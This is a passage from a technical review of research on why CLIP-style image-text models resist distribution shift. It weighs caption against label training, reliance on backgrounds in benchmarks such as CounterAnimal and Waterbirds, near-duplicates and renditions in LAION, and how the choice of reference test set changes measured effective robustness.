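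Part of the ImageNet-Captions experiment agrees with the theory. The model trained on templates alone was no more robust than the label-trained one, as the theory predicts for the second dataset. The theory predicts the same for the first dataset if the label-trained network does not suffer the full loss of robustness from memorising its exceptions.

The result for the original Flickr captions is harder to fit to the theory. Those captions probably were not rich in the theory's sense, because if they were, caption training should have had an advantage on at least some shifts. Most of them name the class, but the second row of the cow table already assumes captions that give only the name. A rich caption would also describe, for example, what a particular rocking chair looks like or what else is in the room, and Flickr captions often leave out such details. ImageNet-Captions also has only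 999 classes, too few for the second mechanism to overcome a very strong spurious feature.

The theory also assumes a particular kind of shift, in which the test images contain only familiar features in new combinations, such as a known animal on a known background. A covariance computed from photographs carries little information about the pencil lines in ImageNet-Sketch or the paintings in ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, most of the spurious correlations in ImageNet presumably still hold. ObjectNet, with its random backgrounds, is closest to the shift in the theory. Caption training had its small lead there, which suggests a link to the theory, but changing the network had as large an effect.

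The null result is therefore most reliable on ImageNetV2, where the theory predicts little effect. But if the misleading cues are nearly the same in both test sets, avoiding them also cannot explain much of CLIP's own advantage on ImageNetV2.

Kempf and colleagues' DomainNet mixtures, on which caption training did better than label training, come closer to the theory's conditions. Some captions mentioned the image's style or a dog's breed, which the labels left out. The first dataset suggests that the breeds mattered more, because they describe variation in the core feature, while style is closer to a spurious feature. Kempf and colleagues did not test the two separately.

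A direct test would be to keep the ImageNet-Captions photographs and write several sets of captions for them. One set would name only the object, a second would describe its appearance, a third would describe only the background, and a fourth would list the other objects in the scene. The test images would show familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings. The theory predicts that describing the object or listing the other objects would raise effective robustness, but describing only the background would not. If none of the captions made a difference, the linear model would be a poor guide to how real encoders learn.

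## Do trained CLIP models rely less on misleading features?

Experiments with trained networks support parts of both theories, but few isolate the effect of caption matching. In the best-known test on natural photographs, CLIP-style models are mostly less robust than ImageNet models of equal accuracy. The result reverses when researchers use an ImageNet model to choose the test photographs.

### Digits on coloured backgrounds

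The cleanest test in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* uses MNIST's handwritten digits. Xue and colleagues trained networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. In the training images, 99.5% of the low digits had a background in one of three shades of blue, and 99.5% of the high digits had a red background. The test images had random colours. A network that used only colour would be right on 99.5% of the training images and half of the test images.

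Each caption was a list of 200 numbers. One number described the digit, another the colour, and the rest were noise. A detailed caption gave the value for the exact digit, while a vague one gave only the average for the digit's half of the range. The researchers varied the colour detail in the same way.

The results match the theory for the first dataset, the cow on grass. When enough captions gave the exact digit, the model trained with CLIP's loss beat the supervised model on randomly coloured images. It lost much of its robustness when the captions were vague about the digit, while detail about the colour made hardly any difference. The supervised model was the most accurate on new images coloured like the training set, so the CLIP-trained model's advantage does not come from higher accuracy in general.

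However, the supervised network learned only which half of the range each digit belonged to, while detailed captions identified the digit itself. Since nearly all the low digits were on blue, colour couldn't help distinguish a 2 from a 3. A classifier trained to name all ten digits would also have had to learn their shapes. The experiment shows that detailed supervision helps, but without that comparison it's hard to tell how much matching images to captions adds.

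### Captions against labels on photographs

Xue and colleagues made the same comparison on COCO and on 296,801 images from Conceptual Captions. They trained a three-layer network on image vectors from OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, with its weights frozen, rather than training full models. For contrastive training, a second small network processed the vectors from CLIP's frozen text encoder. They trained each version at 11 widths and plotted average accuracy on six ImageNet test sets against accuracy on held-out images from the training collection.

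Contrastively trained models were more robust than supervised models on both collections. On Conceptual Captions, this held for four CLIP image encoders. Replacing the captions with class labels reduced the advantage. But the contrastive models were less accurate on the held-out images, so the two had roughly similar accuracy on the ImageNet sets. Xue and colleagues expect a clearer benefit with more data, but they did not test this.

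The labels may have given supervised networks an advantage on the held-out images. An automatic labeller produced the labels for Conceptual Captions, so a supervised network could learn the labeller's tendencies and gain accuracy on held-out images labelled the same way, without gaining any on ImageNet. The text-based classifier could not gain accuracy this way. Shi and colleagues identified the same problem with using ImageNet as the reference set.

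The experiment on Conceptual Captions also did not confirm the theory's prediction that supervised contrastive learning would be less robust than SimCLR because it merges core and spurious features. Supervised contrastive learning was about as robust as SimCLR and ordinary supervised training.

The third experiment tested whether comparing an image with the captions of other images in its own class improves robustness. Xue and colleagues removed those captions from the negatives in CLIP's loss, and robustness fell. The effect was not evident in the small networks, so they trained whole models from scratch on 25% to 100% of the data. They suggest the small networks had too little capacity to respond to the change. Removing captions also leaves each image with fewer negatives, so a useful control would remove the same number of negatives at random.

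### Why the ImageNet-Captions result was different

Fang and colleagues found no such advantage for captions on ImageNet-Captions. The most important difference is probably that they trained their image encoders from scratch, while both of Xue and colleagues' small networks used image vectors from frozen encoders already trained on 400 million captioned images. The supervised network resembles a probe on CLIP, and the contrastive one resembles CLIP's zero-shot classifier, so a gap between them may mainly reflect how much robustness CLIP loses when a classifier learns from labels.

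The captions also differ, since COCO's annotators described what was in the picture and Flickr users often did not. This difference fits the theory, as does the fall in robustness when labels replaced the captions. The third experiment avoids the frozen encoders, but it compares two versions of CLIP's loss and has no supervised model. It can therefore show that comparisons within a class help CLIP-style training, but not that such training works better than training on labels.

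### Objects on coloured backgrounds

Wang and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that caption matching can fail, built ColoredCOCO, a coloured dataset with nine classes of object. In the training data, each class appears on its own colour 80% of the time and on one of ten other colours otherwise. In the test data, the classes appear on colours that belonged to other classes.

The researchers fine-tuned two of OpenAI's CLIP models with CLIP's loss, using captions that named either the object alone or the object and its background colour. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same image encoders with ordinary supervised training. Neither kind of caption meaningfully improved robustness.

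This is weaker evidence against Xue and colleagues' theory than it seems. Neither caption describes what distinguishes an object from others of its class, which is the detail the theory requires. Under the theory, naming the background should make little difference, as it did with the digits. The experiment is therefore consistent with both theories.

Wang and colleagues also tried idealised captions, in case CLIP's text encoder was too weak to use the real ones. Across 24 settings with two to ten classes, contrastive and supervised training never differed by more than about 4 points, and neither was consistently ahead. The largest gap, on examples where the misleading feature was reversed, was between 48.0% for contrastive training and 52.1% for supervised training, and both figures had error margins of more than 5 points.

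### Animals in unusual places

CounterAnimal, the main benchmark from Wang and colleagues, uses unaltered photographs from the nature site iNaturalist. The researchers collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested one CLIP-style model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, the "easy" group contains photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate, and the "hard" group contains those with the background on which it was least accurate. The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

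The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. The easy background is usually the more common one on the web. Wang and colleagues counted backgrounds in search results from LAION-5B, a larger LAION collection, and found the easy background more often for 36 of the 44 animals.

Every CLIP-style model in their main results was less accurate on the hard group, and so was every ImageNet model:

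| Image encoder | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, used to choose the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
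| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 59.6 | 39.2 | 20.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better-filtered data help, while more data alone does not. Training a ViT-B/16 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, which is a fifth the size, reduced the drop by only about a point. Replacing the ViT-B/16 with the much larger ViT-bigG/14 reduced the drop from 20.0 points to 10.6.

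Most of that last improvement comes from higher accuracy. If the ViT-bigG/14 had kept the smaller model's gap on the logit scale, its drop would still have shrunk to 13.0 points. By the same calculation, the higher accuracy from training a ViT-L/14 on DataComp instead of LAION-2B would alone have reduced the drop from 16.0 points to 11.3. The actual drop was 9.4 points. Model size and data filtering therefore each seem to reduce the drop by only about 2 points beyond the effect of higher accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold when they measure effective robustness.

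### The choice of photographs decides the winner

The project page for *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* states that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP. The paper limits this claim to the spurious features that CounterAnimal captures. This limit matters because the photographs were selected using a CLIP-style model, which partly explains that model's own drop. The drop shrank from 30.2 points to 23.5 when OpenAI's 80 prompt templates replaced the single template used for selection.

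Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the choice by building a second version, CounterAnimal-I, with an ImageNet ResNet-50 as the selecting model. The next table compares five CLIP-style models with the ImageNet model closest to each in accuracy on the easy group. The pairs differ by less than 0.7 points on that group. The figures are the CLIP-style model's lead on the hard group in points, a simple calculation from the published accuracies. (DFN is another heavily filtered web collection.)

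| CLIP-style model | Photographs chosen with a CLIP-style model | Photographs chosen with an ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | +0.4 | +9.9 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | −4.7 | +8.1 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| ViT-B/16, DFN | −4.4 | +4.7 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | −1.6 | +3.2 |

Each kind of model does worse, relative to the other kind, on the photographs chosen with a model of its own kind, because those photographs were selected for backgrounds on which that model was less accurate. This supports Wang and colleagues' more careful claim that CLIP-style models and ImageNet models learn different spurious features, and their warning that older test sets, such as ImageNet-A, were designed mainly for ImageNet models. These results do not show which kind of model relies more on backgrounds overall. The CLIP-style models' leads in the last column are larger than their deficits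 in the middle one, but the two models used for selection differ in accuracy, and neither benchmark is a neutral sample.

CounterAnimal also can't isolate the effect of caption matching, because the models in each comparison learned from different images. LAION may contain more polar bears on snow than ImageNet does, and a classifier trained on LAION images might then have the same weakness. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to train one model with captions and another with labels on the same photographs, then test both models on both versions.

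### Is the background really the problem?

The easy and hard photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model to cut out the animal, placed it on plain grey and cropped the picture around it. This reduced the gap for a CLIP ViT-L/14 from 15.0 points to 8.5, but the gap should have disappeared if the background caused all of it.

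The gap fell only from 17.0 points to 15.2 with AlphaCLIP, a CLIP variant that receives the object's outline as well as the background. In an appendix, gaps of about 10 and 6 points remain for two CLIP models. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds contribute to the gap, but that the hard photographs may also be harder for other reasons.

Even the reduction in the gap from 15.0 to 8.5 points may overstate the role of the background. Cropping also enlarges the animal, which would narrow the gap if animals in the hard photographs tend to be smaller. The researchers used the correct label to choose among possible crops, but this does not seem to explain the result, since a method that did not use the label left a similar gap of 8.8 points.

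*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) looked at individual mistakes instead. Its method groups similar patches of an image, hides one group at a time from CLIP's image encoder and measures how much the image's similarity to the predicted class falls. A mistake counts as background-driven if the patches that matter most lie mainly outside the animal.

By this measure, the background causes 6.2% of a CLIP ViT-B/16's errors on the easy photographs and 7.3% on the hard ones. The model misclassifies 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, so background-driven errors affect about 2.0% and 3.4% of the images in each group, respectively. They would account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. About 60% of the errors are confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Poses can also differ between the groups, as they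 do for the flamingos.

This probably understates the effect of the background. A model that can barely tell two similar animals apart may normally rely on the surroundings to decide. When the usual surroundings are missing, it may choose the wrong animal based only on the animal's appearance. Agarwal and colleagues would count that as a fine-grained confusion, although the unusual background caused it. They also show that a correct answer can depend on the background, as when CLIP recognises a water ouzel, a river bird, largely from the water around it.

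Their own benchmark, COVAR, changes one thing at a time. An image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 new settings each. The accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 fell by 23.8 points on average, with losses ranging from almost none for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the edited pictures may explain some of this loss, but the results suggest that backgrounds matter for some classes.

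Accuracy fell further when the object's size or the viewpoint changed along with the background. The same model scored 52.2% with only the background changed, 26.1% when the viewpoint changed too, and 25.0% when the size changed too. The share of errors caused by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9% with the change in size but hardly changed with the viewpoint. Size and background therefore interact, perhaps because a small object gives the model less information. All 18 CLIP variants tested had the same two weaknesses, including the most accurate one, which fell from 65.2% to 39.3% when the size changed.

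Despite these objections, *SwordBench* (2026) still describes the drop on CounterAnimal as evidence that CLIP relies partly on the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) rebuilds the data so that each animal appears in only one kind of setting during training, and then tests on the reverse pairings. This lets researchers control the correlation between animal and setting, but it tests a model after further training on labelled photographs, so it provides little evidence about what CLIP learned from captions.

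### The same birds on water and land

Waterbirds isolates the effect of the background better because its makers pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto both water and land backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on it. The model recognised 88.3% of water birds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of land birds on land but 90.5% on water. CLIP clearly uses the background here, more so for water birds.

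Rubinstein and colleagues report each model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. This accuracy was 83.6% for a CLIP ViT-L/14 and 72.9% for a CLIP ResNet-50. Isolating the bird raised these figures to 96.0% and 92.5%, again when the researchers used the correct label to choose the cut-out. Without the label, the ViT-L/14 reached 86.8%.

Most of the ResNet-50 classifiers in the same comparison scored between about 86% and 92%, above CLIP's ResNet-50. But they used methods designed to resist spurious features, and such methods normally train on Waterbirds itself, whereas CLIP was not trained on the task. An ordinary classifier trained on CLIP's images would be a fairer comparison. The figures show that caption matching does not make a model immune to misleading backgrounds, but not whether it reduces their effect.

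### A trade between two kinds of mistake

Comparing classifiers on the same image encoder removes the difference in training images. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *From What to How* by splitting CLIP's image vectors into 30,000 components, many of which respond to a recognisable thing. For each prediction, they estimated how much switching off a component would change the score. They could then look for components that affected the answer but had little to do with the class.

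Classifiers built from text were less affected by spurious correlations in a particular dataset than linear classifiers trained on the same image vectors. Similarly, *Spuriosity Rankings* found that training a classifier on ImageNet labels removes much of CLIP's advantage on images without the usual cues. Dreyer and colleagues found that a linear classifier for skin lesions could learn to rely on irrelevant background features, and that correcting this made it more robust.

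The text-based classifiers, however, were more easily misled by words with several meanings, compound names and writing in the picture. A name such as "cabbage butterfly" contains the name of something else, and a classifier that is given class numbers instead of names can't confuse the two for that reason. The researchers found hundreds of such unexpected components, and larger CLIP models had the problem too. Text prompts therefore help a classifier avoid some of the misleading cues in a labelled dataset but introduce new ones that come from language.

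## How do captions decide which images a model sees?

Captions give a model information about each image, but they also affect which web images enter the training set. OpenAI found CLIP's image-text pairs by searching their text, and YFCC-15M includes only photographs with an English title or description. If choosing images by their text produces a more varied collection, language contributes to CLIP's robustness through the choice of images. Comparing two models trained on the same photographs cannot detect this contribution, because both models benefit from it.

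### Choosing by text and choosing by sight

ImageNet's makers also started with a web search, but they then had people look at the results and keep the images that showed the class. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, asked what ImageNet would look like if its makers had gone by the text alone. They searched LAION-400M for captions containing the name of an ImageNet class, which gave 21 million matches. They then kept only captions close in meaning to the class's name and dictionary definition, as judged by CLIP's text encoder. This step matters for a class such as "cougar", whose synonym "puma" usually means a brand on the web. After a few more exclusions, they had 822,000 images in 915 classes, which they called LAIONet. (Wen and colleagues used a larger collection of the same name to study uneven classes.)

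Classifiers trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet's validation images. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy differed by only about 2 points, so the LAIONet images do not seem harder in general. CLIP may have had an advantage, since its text encoder helped choose the captions. But ImageNet classifiers were also 10 to 15 points less accurate on a version built with a different text encoder.

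Shirali and Hardt measured variety by comparing the CLIP vectors of images within each class. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were significantly less alike than ImageNet's. The classifiers tended to do worse in the classes where LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet.

They explain the difference with a causal argument. Let $X$ be an image, $T$ its text and $S = 1$ the decision to include it. If that decision depends only on the text, then for any given text it reveals nothing more about the image:

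$$p(X \mid T, S = 1) = p(X \mid T).$$

A caption such as "our new rocking chair" gives little information about the angle, the lighting or the room. Images selected using such captions should therefore be about as varied as pictures of rocking chairs on the web. An annotator, however, sees the whole image and may reject a chair that is half hidden or photographed from behind. The decision then depends directly on $X$, so the equation no longer holds, and typical views become too common in the dataset.

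The best evidence for this comes from ImageNetV2, which has three versions that differ in how many annotators had to accept an image. On average, 93% of annotators accepted each image in the strictest version and 73% in the loosest. As the selection became looser, the images in a class became more varied and the set resembled LAIONet more. Shirali and Hardt also looked for the LAION captions closest to the Flickr captions in ImageNet-Captions, and the images with those captions were more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes. This is weaker evidence because Flickr and the wider web contain different pictures, regardless of how one selects them.

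LAION's makers also used a CLIP filter that depended on the image, though, so they did not select images by text alone. The filter presumably favours typical images, in which case selecting by text alone would give even more variety. A larger gap in the argument is that Shirali and Hardt tested existing classifiers on LAIONet but did not train new ones on it. They show that selection by text goes with more varied images, but they don't show that this variety makes a model robust. Researchers could test that by selecting two training sets of the same size from one pool of web images, one by caption and one with annotators, and training the same classifier on each.

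Searching by caption can only find images that the source contains. The word "dog" fits a drawing as well as a photograph, so a text search of the whole web returns both. The same search on a photo-sharing site returns mostly photographs, which is probably why training on YFCC images improved accuracy on sketches so little in Feuer and colleagues' experiments.

### Removing the images closest to the test

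A web collection may contain images nearly identical to the test images, which would make CLIP's robustness much less impressive. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. CLIP was also more accurate on test images that had a close match in LAION, recognising about 35% of the sketches without a similar training image and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

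The researchers then made LAION no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet is. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was even more similar to the test image. They started from about 200 million deduplicated LAION images, added the ImageNet training photographs with template captions, and trained a ViT-B/32 on each version of the dataset.

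| Images removed from training | Number removed (millions) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

An ordinary ImageNet model with 68% accuracy would score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The CLIP-style model scored about 36 points higher than that before the close matches were removed and about 31 points higher afterwards, so close matches explain only a small part of its advantage.

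The procedure removes a sketch of a dog if it resembles a test image, but it leaves many other sketches in the training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether a model could learn to recognise sketched dogs from sketched cats and photographed dogs.

### Removing the drawings altogether

A year later, some of the same researchers removed the whole style. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images kept fine texture, while renditions had flat or simplified texture, as in most drawings and paintings. The researchers trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set them so that a label of natural or rendition was right about 98% of the time. The classifiers picked out 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from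 the 200 million. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION but only about 0.4% of ImageNet by the same strict standard.

The researchers trained about 28 CLIP-style models on different selections of images. The table gives average accuracy for four of them, each trained on about 57 million images. The test sets are the usual ImageNet and DomainNet ones, cleaned with the same classifiers.

| Training images | Natural test images (%) | Renditions (%) |
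|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Natural images, 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, the model was slightly better on photographs but less than half as accurate on renditions. This drop in accuracy on renditions was about the same at every training-set size from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would make up for the missing renditions.

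By the strict standard, at least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 study's largest removal, or about 12 million, were renditions. So the model had still seen plenty of drawings, but not the ones closest to the test images.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe CLIP's ability to generalise to new styles as an illusion created by web-scale data. That fits the results for drawings. On the photographs in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, however, their plots of effective robustness show that models trained only on natural images were as far above the ImageNet trend as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Renditions in the training data therefore explain much of CLIP's advantage on sketches and paintings, but none of its advantage on photographs.

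The researchers did not control which objects appeared in each selection, so the natural images may have included fewer examples of some classes. This probably matters little because accuracy on natural test images did not fall. They also discarded nearly two-thirds of LAION as ambiguous, including pictures that mix photographs with drawn elements. Such pictures might help a model connect the two styles.

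Training on photographs still helps somewhat with recognising drawings. The more natural images a model had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on them. The paper's text gives the best mixture as one to three natural images for each rendition, but a figure caption reverses the ratio.

### Can sketches of cats help with sketches of dogs?

Kempf and colleagues tested this with their mixtures of ImageNet-Captions and DomainNet. Besides adding other styles to the photographs, they tried adding sketches of some classes and testing on sketches of others:

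| Training images | Accuracy on sketches of the 15 tested classes (%) |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| Photographs, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1 |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| The same, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
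| Photographs, other styles, and sketches of all DomainNet classes | 44.3 |

Sketches of other DomainNet classes did not help and may have done slight harm. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut and tends to assign any sketch to one of the classes it saw as sketches in training. Those classes were among the possible answers in the test. When the training sketches showed classes that were not possible answers, accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points. The shortcut is a plausible explanation, although these sketches also came from a different source, ImageNet-Sketch.

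The best mixture without sketches of the tested classes closed about 70% of the gap between photographs alone (19.5%) and the full set (44.3%). This supports Kempf and colleagues' explanation that the model in the 2023 removal experiment kept most of its accuracy because many sketches of other things remained. A large web collection also contains sketches of far more things than the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which should weaken the shortcut.

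The method does not work for every style. For DomainNet's quick doodles, a model trained on all the other styles and on doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of doodles from those classes but only 1.7% from the classes whose doodles it had not seen. Kempf and colleagues thought that captions naming the style might keep the doodles apart from other images. Removing the style from the captions brought the image vectors closer together, but accuracy on the classes without training doodles was still only 0.7%. Inside the network, doodles shared fewer important neurons with the other styles than those styles shared with each other. Training on a variety of styles therefore seems to help only if the network processes the new style much like a familiar one.

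These training sets had between about 0.5 million and 10 million images, so the exact percentages say little about CLIP itself.

### How much depends on the reference test set?

Renditions cannot explain the advantage that CLIP-style models still have on photographs. This advantage may come from the more varied photographs included when images are selected by caption, or from how researchers measure robustness. Shi and colleagues argue that it comes from the measurement, since ImageNet accuracy understates the general ability of a model trained on data other than ImageNet.

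An invented example shows how their two reference sets deal with this. Model A, trained on ImageNet, scores 70% on ImageNet and 45% on labelled web images. Model B, trained on web images, scores 50% and 65%. Both score 50% on a shifted test set. If ImageNet is the only reference, B looks robust, because it matches A on the shifted set despite being 20 points less accurate on ImageNet. If the web images are the only reference, A looks robust for the same reason. Now suppose that the baseline uses both accuracies, $x$ on ImageNet and $y$ on the web images:

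$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta) = 0.5\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{logit}(y) - 0.3.$$

It predicts 50.6% for A and 50.2% for B, so neither has an advantage.

The effect also occurs without captions. Shi and colleagues compared ordinary ImageNet classifiers with CIFAR-10 classifiers on CIFAR-10.2, another recreation of the CIFAR-10 test set. The ImageNet classifiers' average effective robustness was 3.9 points with CIFAR-10 as the only reference, but 0.6 points with both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as references.

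For LAION, the second reference set was 20,400 held-out images in 408 classes, with labels taken from the captions. The next table gives average effective robustness in points, first with ImageNet as the only reference and then with both sets. Shi and colleagues trained 14 models on 15 million LAION images and used them in fitting the baseline. They also tested public ViT-B/32 models that were trained on LAION-400M and not used in the fit.

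| Shifted test set | 14 models trained on 15 million LAION images | Public models trained on LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 → 0.0 | 4.7 → 0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 → −0.7 | 39.8 → 7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 → −1.1 | 38.9 → −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 → 1.8 | 6.9 → −1.4 |
| Average | 6.0 → 0.0 | 22.6 → 1.3 |

The public models are the fairer test, because fitting a baseline to a group of models tends to pull that group's average towards zero. They keep only 1.3 of their 22.6 points, and nearly all of what remains is on ImageNet-R. With the second reference set, the baseline also predicts shifted accuracy much better, and its $R^2$ on ImageNet-R rises from 0.216 to 0.982.

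Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP-style models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. This is correct by their definition, but it means something different for drawings than for photographs. LAION contains many renditions, so the LAION reference set presumably does too, and a model that has learned to recognise drawings will score higher on it. That higher score raises the baseline prediction for the model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. The model is still much better at recognising sketches than an ImageNet classifier, but under the new measure this advantage counts as an effect of its training images. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that test sets like ImageNet-Sketch may no longer count as shifted for models trained on web data.

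The advantage itself is more doubtful on ImageNetV2, whose images closely resemble ImageNet's. The public models' lead there falls from 4.7 points to 0.4. Much of the lead on photographs that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found for models trained only on natural images may come from the same effect, because their plots use only ImageNet as a reference. Retesting those models with a second reference set would settle this. The question remains open for OpenAI's CLIP because its training data is private.

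### Why identical training images make the comparison fairer

Two models trained on the same YFCC photographs are both at a disadvantage on ImageNet. Using ImageNet as the only reference set overstates the robustness of both by about the same amount, so the error largely cancels when researchers compare them with each other. Their shared robustness advantage over models trained on ImageNet may be partly or wholly an artefact, but a difference between the two needs another explanation.

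Shi and colleagues designed their method for models with different training data and do not recommend it as a replacement when the data is the same. Among models trained on LAION, the ranking by effective robustness on ImageNetV2 tended to reverse when it used both references instead of LAION alone. Shi and colleagues suggest using both measures.

Training on the same images does not remove the problem completely, because models can still differ in how closely their labels match the reference set. On ImageNet-Captions, only the label-trained models learned from ImageNet's own labels. Any habits they picked up from ImageNet's labellers would raise their accuracy on ImageNet in particular, making them look less robust. That bias would favour the caption-trained models, yet Fang and colleagues found no clear advantage for caption-trained models.
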